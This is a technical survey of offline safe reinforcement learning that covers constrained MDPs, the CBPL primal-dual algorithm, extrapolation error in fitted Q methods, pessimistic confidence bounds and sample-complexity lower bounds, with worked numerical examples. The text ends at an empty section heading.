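# Pessimistic and distribution-correction methods for offline safe reinforcement learning

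## Learning under a cost limit from recorded data, and the fitted Q game

Offline safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to make good sequences of decisions from recorded data alone, while keeping some measure of harm or expense under a limit. Reinforcement learning in general searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most of its algorithms learn by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator but can harm people when the trials involve patients, students or customers. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that accurate simulators of people are hard to build. Offline methods avoid this risk by learning from logs of past decisions. Safe methods add the limit, for example by requiring a car that is rewarded for speed to also stay near the middle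 of its lane.

Recorded data contain the outcomes of the actions taken but little information about other actions. To deal with this gap, pessimistic methods use low estimates of reward and high estimates of cost where the data are sparse, while distribution-correction methods reweight the records to resemble those another policy would have produced. Both are easiest to understand by comparison with an older algorithm, constrained batch policy learning (CBPL). *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) presented CBPL as the first approach of its kind. Its proof assumes data that cover every policy the algorithm might try.

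### The constrained problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has states $s$, actions $a$, unknown transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$, costs $c_1,\dots,c_m$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later steps count less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted total of reward,

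$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big],$$

and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the same sum with the $i$-th cost in place of the reward. With a limit $\tau_i$ on each cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le\tau_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that counts as safe in this literature can still have very bad episodes. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 10 in the tenth meets a limit of 1.

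A second description of a policy turns out to be more convenient for much of the theory. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

These shares add up to 1, and any value is a weighted sum over them: $J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. If $\gamma=0.99$ and every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 5 on the discounted cost allows the policy to spend up to 5% of its discounted time on unsafe steps. Reward and cost are linear in $d^\pi$, even though they depend on the policy itself in a complicated way.

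The standard tool for a constrained problem is the Lagrangian, which folds the limits into the objective by putting a price on cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-\tau_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

Each cost multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the penalty per unit of the $i$-th cost. When the multipliers are fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no cost limits and the reward $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$.

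In the offline setting, the learner cannot try out actions and has only a fixed set of records $(s,a,r,c,s')$ from a behavior policy, which may be a mixture of several policies and may itself break the limits. Even checking a candidate policy is hard. A classifier can be checked against a fairness constraint by running it over the training data and counting, but a new driving policy would have reached different states from those in the log. Its cost therefore has to be estimated from data that another policy generated, which is called off-policy evaluation.

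Importance sampling, the textbook way to evaluate a candidate policy from recorded data, multiplies together the ratios between the candidate's and the logging policy's action probabilities along each trajectory. The estimate is unbiased but close to useless over long horizons, because the product can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the logging policy chose between two actions by coin flip and the candidate is deterministic, only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches the candidate for 20 steps, and all the others get weight zero. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Their remedy, which most of the field uses, is to estimate value functions, which can combine pieces of different trajectories that pass through the same state.

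### Mixtures and Slater's condition

Suppose the policy class contains only a fast policy with return 10 and cost 2 and a cautious policy with return 4 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1. The fast policy breaks the limit, so the best allowed single policy has return 4. With multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is $10-2\lambda+\lambda=10-\lambda$ for the fast policy and $4+\lambda$ for the cautious one. The larger of the two is smallest at $\lambda=3$, where both equal 7. The dual problem therefore has value 7 while the original problem has value 4, and no multiplier leads to a single policy whose cost is exactly at the limit.

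Mixing closes this gap. If a fair coin toss at the start of each episode decides which policy to follow until the episode ends, the average reward is 7 at an average cost of 1. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) explain in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* why this works in general. When a policy is drawn once per episode, the occupancy measures of all possible mixtures form the convex hull of the original ones, so the problem becomes optimizing a linear objective over a convex set. In the example, however, half of all episodes run a policy whose cost is twice the limit, so the limit holds only on average over the coin toss.

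Convexity alone does not quite settle the matter. The usual extra assumption is Slater's condition, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. It gives strong duality, meaning that

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda),$$

so that searching over prices finds the true constrained optimum. It also keeps the best price finite. Hong and colleagues write the room to spare as a margin $\varphi$: some policy $\pi_0$ has $J_{c_i}(\pi_0)\le\tau_i-\varphi/(1-\gamma)$ for every cost. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy earns more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. At the best multiplier $\lambda^*$, the optimal value is at least $L(\pi_0,\lambda^*)$, which is at least $\sum_i\lambda_i^*\,\varphi/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

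$$\sum_i\lambda^*_i\le \frac{1}{\varphi}.$$

An algorithm can therefore search only a bounded range of Lagrange multipliers. In the two-policy example, the same argument gives $\lambda^*\le(7-4)/1=3$, and the optimal multiplier is exactly 3.

Both Le and colleagues and Hong and colleagues treat the condition as mild because one can always loosen the limit a little to satisfy it. This is enough for duality, but loosening the limit only slightly gives a small margin, and the bound $1/\varphi$ is then too large to be of much use.

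### How CBPL runs

CBPL takes its structure from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2018), which treats the Lagrangian as the payoff in a zero-sum game. One player picks the classifier and the other picks the multipliers. Over repeated rounds, their average play converges to the equilibrium, which solves the constrained problem, even if the individual rounds are poor. Le and colleagues keep the game but replace the classifier with a policy. They minimize a loss $\ell$ instead of maximizing reward, so the Lagrangian becomes $J_\ell(\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i(J_{c_i}(\pi)-\tau_i)$. The multipliers sum to a fixed total $B$ that the user sets. An extra multiplier, attached to a dummy constraint that always holds, takes up whatever part of $B$ is not assigned to the real constraints.

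Each round starts from the current multipliers $\lambda_t$ and looks for the policy that does best at those prices. CBPL does this with fitted Q iteration (FQI), which learns a function $Q(s,a)$ estimating the total future price-adjusted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It starts from an arbitrary $Q_0$ in a chosen function class $F$, for instance a neural network architecture. In iteration $k$ it builds a regression target for every record,

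$$y=\ell+\lambda_t^\top c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s',a'),$$

and fits $Q_k$ to these targets by least squares. After $K$ such regressions, the new policy $\pi_t$ picks the action with the lowest $Q_K(s,a)$ in each state. The minimum in the target runs over all actions, including ones that the data never show in $s'$, and CBPL has no pessimism to hold those estimates in check.

CBPL next estimates the loss and costs of $\pi_t$ by off-policy evaluation, using fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced in the same paper. FQE runs the same chain of regressions as FQI, except that the target uses $Q_{k-1}(s',\pi_t(s'))$, the value of the action that $\pi_t$ would take, instead of the minimum over actions. One run estimates the loss $J_\ell(\pi_t)$ and a separate run estimates each cost $J_{c_i}(\pi_t)$. These separate estimates are needed because the $Q$ function from the first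 step combines the loss and costs using the current Lagrange multipliers, so it does not show which limit the policy breaks.

The estimated costs then move the prices by an exponentiated-gradient update,

$$\lambda_{t+1,i}=B\,\frac{\lambda_{t,i}\,e^{\eta z_i}}{\sum_j\lambda_{t,j}\,e^{\eta z_j}},\qquad z_i=\widehat J_{c_i}(\pi_t)-\tau_i,$$

with a step size $\eta$ and with $z=0$ for the dummy slot. A violated limit has positive $z_i$, so its share of the budget goes up. (The published algorithm, in Le and colleagues' conference paper as well as in the preprint, prints $e^{-\eta z_i}$. That would make a broken limit cheaper, and it must be a slip of sign, because the multiplier player maximizes.)

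CBPL also keeps the uniform mixture $\hat\pi$ of all policies so far and the average of all multipliers. After each round, it computes the Lagrangian of the mixture with the entire budget $B$ placed on the worst-violated limit, and the Lagrangian that a fresh FQI run achieves against the average multiplier. If the two values differ by less than a tolerance $\omega$, neither player can gain much by changing strategy, and the algorithm returns the mixture.

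Le and colleagues bound the number of rounds by $16B^2V_c^2\log(m+1)/\omega^2$, where $V_c$ is the largest possible value of a constraint cost. The bound is very loose in practice. For one constraint with $V_c=1$, $B=30$ and a tolerance $\omega$ of 0.1, it comes to about a million rounds, each with two FQI runs and four FQE runs. The corresponding step size $\eta$ would be under 0.001, whereas Le and colleagues set $\eta=50$ in their grid-world experiment, which also had one constraint and $B=30$.

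### Coverage and function classes

The theory of offline reinforcement learning relies on two kinds of assumptions, one about the data and the other about the functions that the learner can represent.

For the data, write $d^D$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the records. The density ratio of a policy is $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, and the concentrability coefficient is a bound on its size, in the simplest version the maximum

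$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

If a policy spends 20% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, $C_\pi$ is at least 20. If the policy visits a pair that is not in the data, $C_\pi$ is infinite. The coefficient matters because regression controls the average error over the data, but we need the average error over the pairs the policy would visit. The root-mean-square error over those pairs can be up to $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ times the error over the data. Other papers replace the maximum ratio with the square root of the average squared ratio over the data. The square of that quantity never exceeds the maximum and can be far smaller.

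Full coverage means that $C_\pi$ stays bounded for every policy in the class. Partial coverage requires this for only one good policy, such as an optimal policy among those that meet the limits. Full coverage is a much stronger condition. Jiang and Xie describe a deterministic decision tree in which each path from the root is a policy. Whatever the data distribution, some policy has a coefficient at least as large as the number of paths, which is more than a million with two actions and 20 steps. Partial coverage of one path holds if the log follows that path.

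On the function side, realizability assumes that the class $F$ contains the function that the learner seeks, usually the true value function $Q^\pi$ of a policy. Some methods make the same assumption about density ratios. In ordinary regression this is about as much as one could ask for. Bellman completeness asks for more. The Bellman update of a function $f$ under a policy $\pi$ is the function

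$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[f(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

and completeness assumes that $\mathcal T^\pi f$ belongs to $F$ for every $f$ in $F$, including all the wrong ones.

The wrong functions in the class matter because FQE can diverge even when the class also contains the true value function. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which this happens with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-parameter linear class. In a two-state example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there is no reward, so the true value is 0 in both states. Let the class consist of functions with the value $w$ in state 1 and $2w$ in state 2, which includes the true value function at $w=0$, and let half of the data come from each state. From a current guess $w_k$, the regression target is $2\gamma w_k$ in both states, and the least-squares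 fit satisfies $5w_{k+1}=6\gamma w_k$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the guess grows by 14% in each iteration, so an initial error of 1 becomes about 700 after 50 iterations. Realizability and coverage both hold here, but completeness fails because the update produces equal values in the two states, and the zero function is the only function in the class with equal values. Each regression therefore fits its target with an error, which carries over into the next target.

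Enlarging $F$ can only help realizability, but it can break completeness, because the update of each added function must also be in $F$. Completeness does hold in some structured cases, such as when transitions and rewards are linear in known features and $F$ is the class of linear functions of those features. Hong and colleagues cite a lower bound by Foster and colleagues showing that coverage and realizable value functions are not enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data, so a method that drops completeness needs some other assumption.

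### What the 2019 theorem requires

CBPL's guarantee assumes completeness for FQI's update (the one with the minimum) and for the evaluation update of every policy that the algorithm returns. Its coverage assumption is stronger than full coverage as defined above. For each number of steps $k$, let $\beta(k)$ be the largest density ratio, relative to the data, that any sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ can produce after $k$ steps, with a different policy allowed at every step. The coefficient in the theorem is the weighted average

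$$\beta=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\gamma^{k-1}\beta(k),$$

which must be finite.

The arbitrary sequences come from FQI, where each of the $K$ regressions implies a new greedy policy. An error in an early $Q_k$ reaches the final answer through the transitions of each later greedy policy in turn. These policies aren't known in advance, so the proof allows for the worst ones. FQE avoids this problem because it follows a single policy, but it still needs data that cover the states and actions this policy visits at each separate time step.

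The coefficient $\beta$ is infinite if some sequence of policies can reach a state-action pair that has zero probability under the data. Le and colleagues write that $\beta$ is finite for any finite decision process, but their appendix includes this exception. A log from a careful operator who never took the dangerous action therefore has $\beta=\infty$, even in a tiny problem. Their sufficient condition for a finite $\beta$ combines transitions random enough that no policy can concentrate on rare states with a behavior policy that gives every action at least a fixed probability in every state. When transitions are deterministic, $\beta$ can become very large. Their example is a chain in which one action advances a single state and the other returns to the start. If the behavior policy chooses between them by a coin flip, an attempt to go 20 states without a reset succeeds about once in a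 million times, and the number of trajectories needed to learn the policy that always advances grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Now the theorem itself. Let $V_\ell$ and $V_c$ be the largest possible values of loss and cost, let $V=V_\ell+BV_c$, and let $\epsilon$ be the error allowed in each regression. Suppose that the number of records is of order $V^4/\epsilon^2$, times a factor that grows with the complexity of $F$ and with logarithms of the other quantities. Then with high probability the returned mixture $\hat\pi$ satisfies

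$$J_\ell(\hat\pi)\le J_\ell(\pi^*)+\omega+\frac{(4+B)\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\Big(\sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon+2\gamma^{K/2}V\Big)$$

and, for every cost,

$$J_{c_i}(\hat\pi)\le\tau_i+\frac{2(V_\ell+\omega)}{B}+\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\Big(\sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}V}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\Big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limits. The main text of the paper prints $V$ instead of $V_\ell$ in the middle term of the second line. Since $V$ contains $BV_c$, that term could never fall below $2V_c$, and the bound would permit any violation whatsoever. The appendix proves the sharper version given here.

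Under completeness, $\epsilon$ is the only regression error. Without it, the separate bounds for FQI and FQE contain $2d+\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$, where $d$ measures how far one Bellman update can carry a function out of the class, and more data do not reduce $d$. Coverage enters as $\sqrt\beta$, the factor for moving from the data's average to that of the learned policies. The terms in $\gamma^{K/2}$ come from stopping after $K$ regressions and shrink quickly as $K$ grows. FQI's error counts once and FQE's counts $2+B$ times, because the Lagrangian weights the estimated costs by multipliers that total up to $B$. Replacing both errors by the larger of the two forms, with its factor of 2 for FQI, gives the factor $4+B$.

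The proof of the two bounds uses the fact that some policy meets the limits, but it does not use Slater's condition, which serves only to motivate the game. As a result, the middle term of the cost bound, $2(V_\ell+\omega)/B$, stays positive even with perfect estimates. Shrinking it requires a larger $B$, and for large $B$ the required number of records grows like $B^4$, so halving the term can take 16 times as much data. Hong and colleagues use the margin $\varphi$ to show that once $B$ exceeds $1/\varphi$, the possible violation is at most the remaining optimization and estimation error divided by $B-1/\varphi$, so it vanishes with that error at a fixed $B$.

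The sample size also looks too small, because the evaluation bound behind it holds only for a policy fixed in advance, while CBPL evaluates policies that it has just learned from the same records. Jiang and Xie deal with this by making their bounds hold for all policies in the class at once, which adds the logarithm of the class size to the sample requirement. The 2019 theorem has no such term, though adding one would probably not change the general form of the result.

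The bound is a weak practical guide. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ is a million, and Hong and colleagues report that the required sample size scales with the horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$ overall. But the required data grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ for general nonlinear function classes, compared with $1/\epsilon^4$ in earlier analyses of related algorithms.

### The 2019 experiments

Le and colleagues tested CBPL on two small domains. The first was FrozenLake, an $8\times8$ grid in which an agent with four possible moves has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The loss was the failure to reach the goal, the cost was 1 for stepping into a hole, and the limit was 0.1, roughly 75% of the behavior policy's cost. With 5,000 trajectories of data, the gap between CBPL's two players shrank quickly toward zero, the returned policy always stayed within the limit, and its success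 rate approached that of an unconstrained policy trained online. The last result suggests that the limit reduced reward very little here, as expected on a map where falling into a hole also means missing the goal.

Two details qualify the success. According to the appendix, the behavior policy took random actions 95% of the time, which on a small grid comes close to the full coverage that the theorem requires. The guarantee is also loose at this scale. With $B=30$ and a largest possible loss of 1, the term $2V_\ell/B$ alone allows the cost to exceed the limit of 0.1 by about 0.067, so the measured safety was better than the theorem guarantees.

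The second domain, CarRacing, was harder. The state was an image of $96\times96$ color pixels, and the agent chose among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. One constraint limited braking, as a stand-in for smooth driving, and the other limited the distance from the center of the lane. Each limit was 75% of the value that an unconstrained online agent reached. Randomizing that agent's behavior produced a data set of about 94,000 transitions (about 5,000 trajectories according to the conference paper and about 1,500 according to the preprint). CBPL broke the braking limit in the first few rounds and then satisfied both limits, with a driving score close to that of the unconstrained agent.

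The comparison with constant multipliers is probably the most useful part of the experiment. In principle, a suitable constant $\lambda$ makes the game unnecessary, since the penalized problem and the constrained problem can share the same solution. Le and colleagues ran a grid search over constant multipliers with two standard offline algorithms, FQI and least-squares policy iteration. Only about 10% of the policies met both limits, and none of those from least-squares policy iteration did. Small changes in $\lambda$ changed the costs a great deal. The individual policies in CBPL's mixture almost always met the limits, so the mixture was not safe only on average in this task. For users who want a single policy, Le and colleagues suggest picking the member of the mixture with the best FQE estimate.

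They also tested FQE on its own against per-decision importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a learned model of the environment. FQE performed about as well as the doubly robust estimators on FrozenLake and was clearly better on CarRacing. CarRacing trajectories had up to 469 recorded steps under a deterministic policy. Importance sampling typically returned an estimate of 0 there, and the learned model's predictions became inaccurate within a few steps.

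Both domains have a small set of discrete actions. CBPL depends on this because FQI finds its minimum by checking each action. A later attempt to run the game on continuous control diverged.

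## Why fitted Q fails on actions the data do not cover

The weak point of CBPL is that its regression target takes a minimum over all actions, including those missing from the log. For the missing actions, the fitted function has no observed outcomes to fit, so its values are only extrapolations. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

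### How a maximum selects errors and bootstrapping spreads them

Value estimates for unseen actions can be too high or too low, and these errors may cancel on average, but taking a maximum favors the overestimates. Suppose that 12 actions, the number in CarRacing, have equal true values and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest estimate is then about 1.6 above the true value on average. Underestimating an action's value can at most make the policy miss a good action, whereas overestimating it moves the policy towards that action. Likewise, minimizing a cost estimate tends to select an action whose cost the regression underestimates.

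Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning with one table entry per state-action pair, trained on a fixed set of records, converges to the optimal values of a modified decision process. In that process, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the records, and an action without records ends the episode with a payoff equal to the initial value of its table entry. Training never changes that value. A neural network does not store a separate value for each state-action pair, so its value for an unseen action drifts as it fits the others.

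Bootstrapping, the use of one estimate in the target for another, then carries the error to actions that the data do cover. Let $Q_D^\pi$ be the value of a policy computed from the recorded frequencies $P_D$, and let $\epsilon=Q^\pi-Q^\pi_D$ be its error. Fujimoto and colleagues show that

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(P-P_D\big)(s'\mid s,a)\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_D^\pi(s',a')\Big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').$$

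The first sum is the local error from wrong transition frequencies. The second is the discounted error in the values of the actions the policy takes next. A state-action pair with thousands of records and perfect frequencies therefore still has $\gamma$ times the error of its successors. At $\gamma=0.99$, about half of an error remains after it propagates back 69 steps.

Loops make this worse. Suppose a state leads back to itself, and the network always rates some unseen action there 0.05 above the recorded one. If $Q$ is the recorded action's value, its target is $r+\gamma(Q+0.05)$, so $Q$ settles at $(r+0.05\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the excess of 0.05 grows to an overestimate of 4.95.

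An online learner corrects an overestimated value by trying the action, seeing a poor outcome and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can be useful in this setting because it encourages exploration. An offline learner never gets the data that would correct the error. Fujimoto and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy network to choose actions with a high learned value. In one test, two agents trained simultaneously on the same million transitions, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from a trained expert. The offline agent soon moved to non-expert actions, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Value estimates were still unstable on a third data set, made diverse by adding heavy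 noise to the actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same error in Atari games, which have discrete actions, so the error is not limited to continuous ones.

Reweighting the records helps when the data contain the right state-action pairs in the wrong proportions. It cannot help with a pair that has no records, as Fujimoto and colleagues and, more recently, *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) note, because any weight times zero is zero. Distribution-correction methods have the same limit. They can adjust a policy within the data but provide no information about pairs outside them.

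### Ranking actions and meeting a limit

Estimation errors matter more under constraints because cost estimates must be accurate in absolute terms, while reward estimates only need to rank actions. Adding 5 to every reward estimate leaves the best action unchanged, and doubling them all only doubles the multiplier that the Lagrangian game needs. But the algorithm compares cost estimates with a fixed limit. When the limit binds, the game settles where the estimated cost equals the limit, so if FQE understates every policy's cost by 0.1, the final policy's true cost exceeds the limit by 0.1.

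The Lagrange multiplier makes this error worse. When the cost estimate is too low, the constraint appears to have slack, so the algorithm lowers the multiplier. This weakens the penalty on cost and lets the policy move further towards actions whose cost is underestimated.

### An example with three actions

A problem with one state and one step, and therefore no bootstrapping, illustrates these effects. The limit on expected cost is 0.3. The data contain 600 records of action A, 400 of action B and none of action C. For simplicity, the averages for A and B equal their true values.

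| Action | Records | True reward | True cost | Fitted reward | Fitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 400 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

C's true reward and cost are both worse than A's, so no sensible policy uses it. Among policies that use only A and B, one that takes B with probability $p$ has reward $0.4+0.4p$ and cost $0.1+0.4p$. The cost limit $\tau=0.3$ allows $p$ up to 0.5, which gives reward 0.6. Moving probability from A to B adds equal amounts of reward and cost, so the matching multiplier is $\lambda=1$. Both actions then score $r-\lambda c=0.3$, and adding $\lambda\tau=0.3$ brings the Lagrangian to 0.6, equal to the reward of the mixture. The density ratios of this policy are $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$ for A and $0.5/0.4=1.25$ for B, so the data cover the optimal policy well. Full coverage still fails, because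 the density ratio of any policy that uses C is infinite.

With the fitted Q values, C scores $0.9-0.1\lambda$, which beats A by 0.5 and B by $0.1+0.4\lambda$. C therefore scores highest at every multiplier, and raising the multiplier only widens its lead over B. When CBPL evaluates the new policy, the cost regression returns 0.1 for C, well under the limit, so the multiplier falls. With the FrozenLake experiment's settings ($B=30$, $\eta=50$) and an even initial split of the budget, it drops from 15 to about 0.001 in one round.

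CBPL's stopping test does not detect the mistake either. The gap between the two players, computed from the fitted values, is $0.2\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average multiplier. It falls below 0.1 after about 30 rounds, and the algorithm then returns C with an estimated reward of 0.9 and an estimated cost of 0.1. The true reward is 0.2 and the true cost is 0.9, three times the limit, and another million records of A and B would not correct the estimates.

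The fitted values for C are chosen to produce a failure. With fitted values of 0.5 for both reward and cost, C would score 0 at $\lambda=1$, against 0.3 for A and B, and stay out of the solution. But the optimization favors actions whose fitted values are too optimistic. If each unseen action independently has a 5% chance of such an error, the chance that at least one of 20 has it is 64%, and a continuous action space has infinitely many unseen actions.

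### Pessimism in two directions

Pessimistic methods replace the estimated value of a poorly covered action with an unfavorable value that is still consistent with the data. In the Lagrangian $r-\lambda c$, a low reward estimate and a high cost estimate both lower the action's score.

A default that is safe for one quantity can be dangerous for the other. If both tables are initialized at zero, an unseen action has the lowest possible reward and the lowest possible cost, which is cautious for reward but reckless for cost. If the limit in the example were 0.05, no policy on A and B could meet it, but the zero tables would make an equal mixture of A and C look feasible, with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a true cost of 0.5.

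Choosing the action with the higher average reward can fail even when nearly all the data come from the best action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unconstrained example with two actions, whose rewards have means 1 and 0 and noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain $N-1$ records of the good action and one of the bad action. Choosing the action with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation for every $N$. When $N$ is large, the expected loss is about 0.16, because the single record of the bad action exceeds 1 about 16% of the time.

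Subtracting a confidence width from each average corrects this. For an action with $N_a$ records, the width is $\sqrt{2\log(4A/\delta)/N_a}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With $\delta=0.05$, the width for the action with a single record is about 3.2, and the bad action is now chosen only about once in 70,000 times.

The proof takes one line. Let $R^-(a)$ be a valid lower bound on the true mean $R(a)$, let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower bound, and let $a^*$ be the best action. Then

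$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(a^*).$$

The first step holds because $R^-(\hat a)\le R(\hat a)$, and the second because $\hat a$ maximizes $R^-$. Only the uncertainty about the best action remains on the right-hand side. The other actions can have arbitrarily few records, because a wide interval only gives them a low bound. Pessimism therefore needs only partial coverage instead of full coverage. Chen and colleagues use this to bound the error by $4\sqrt{C^*\log(4A/\delta)/N}$, where $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the records. Jiang and Xie add that $a^*$ can be any comparison action, so if the data miss the best one, the rule still does nearly as well as the best action among those with narrow intervals.

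The same method works for the constrained example. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that all four averages are close to their true values, within 0.065 for A and 0.080 for B. The pessimistic costs are then 0.165 for A and 0.58 for B, while C gets reward 0 and cost 1 and drops out. The best mixture under these estimates takes B about 33% of the time, for a true reward of 0.53 and a true cost of 0.23. It gives up 0.07 in reward to be confident of meeting the cost limit, which is roughly the average margin added to the costs times the multiplier of 1. With 100 times as many records, the share of B rises to 48% and the reward to 0.59.

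Too much pessimism can also cause failure. With fewer than 64 records of A, the pessimistic estimate of A's cost would exceed 0.3, and the method would find no acceptable policy, although A alone is well within the limit.

For problems with several steps, Chen and colleagues subtract a similar penalty in every round of value iteration, so that an inflated value at a poorly covered pair cannot spread to earlier states. In a problem with $S$ states, the method needs on the order of $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ records to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, where $C^*$ is now the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy alone. This matches the best rate that any method can achieve.

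The penalty depends on how many records each state-action pair has, so it does not help when almost every state is new. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative for general function classes. For each policy, the method keeps every function in the class that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data, then uses the one that gives the policy the lowest value. The guarantee needs coverage and completeness only for the comparison policy, plus realizable value functions for all policies. Finding the lowest function is computationally easy for linear classes, but for neural networks it requires nested minimization and maximization, which may be intractable.

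### Why coverage and realizable values are not enough

Pessimism removes the need to cover every policy. It doesn't remove the need for assumptions on the function class, because coverage and realizable values are still not enough. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved it. For any number of states $S\ge9$ and any $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, they construct a family of problems with the following properties:

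- There are two actions and at most $S$ states.
- The function class has only two members and contains the true value function of every policy.
- The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for all policies, which is full coverage.
- Any algorithm with fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ records loses at least a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$ on some problem in the family.

Since $S$ can be arbitrarily large, no bound that depends only on coverage, the horizon and the size of the class can hold.

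In the construction, action 1 at the start state leads to a state with a known reward of $3\gamma/8$ per step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. From there, the next state is X with probability $\alpha$ and Y otherwise. X gives a reward of 1 per step, and Y gives none. Intermediate states outside the subset lead to a state Z with probability $\beta$ and to Y otherwise. No policy can reach the intermediate states outside the subset from the start, but the log samples all intermediate states evenly.

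In one version of the problem, half of the intermediate states belong to the subset, with $\alpha=1/4$ and $\beta=3/4$, and action 1 is best. In the other version, a quarter belong to it, with $\alpha=\beta=1/2$, and action 2 is best. Both versions send 1/8 of the sampled intermediate states to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The payoff at Z would distinguish the two versions, but the log has no records from Z, and coverage does not require any because no policy reaches Z. The only other way to distinguish them is to see the same intermediate state more than once, which rarely happens when there are many intermediate states.

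Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage because it comes from extra records of states that don't matter. A log collected by running real policies cannot contain unreachable states, and for that case they prove a second bound. The required number of records is at least of the order of the smallest of $S^{1/3}/(\log S)^2$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $C\ge64$ bounds the concentrability coefficient. This bound is somewhat weaker, but still prohibitive for large problems. Both results carry over to constrained learning, because an unconstrained problem is a constrained one whose limit never binds.

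Every guarantee in this field therefore needs a further assumption, such as CBPL's Bellman completeness. Hong and colleagues instead assume a second function class that contains the density ratio of an optimal policy. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, assume a class of transition models that contains the true one, and show that a pessimistic method can then compete with any policy that the data cover. Other options are to assume deterministic transitions or a stronger coverage condition, which bounds the ratio of the probability of reaching a state in any single transition to that state's probability in the data.

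In the hard family, each of these assumptions requires a very large class. Applying the first version's Bellman update to the second version's value function gives, at an intermediate state, $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times 1/4 inside the subset and times 3/4 outside it. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible subset, and a class of density ratios or transition models would also need a separate member for each. The number of subsets is exponential in $S$, so the logarithm of the class size, which enters the sample requirement, grows in proportion to $S$. The extra assumption keeps the sample requirement small only for someone who already knows a good deal about the problem.

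### The cost of policies along the way

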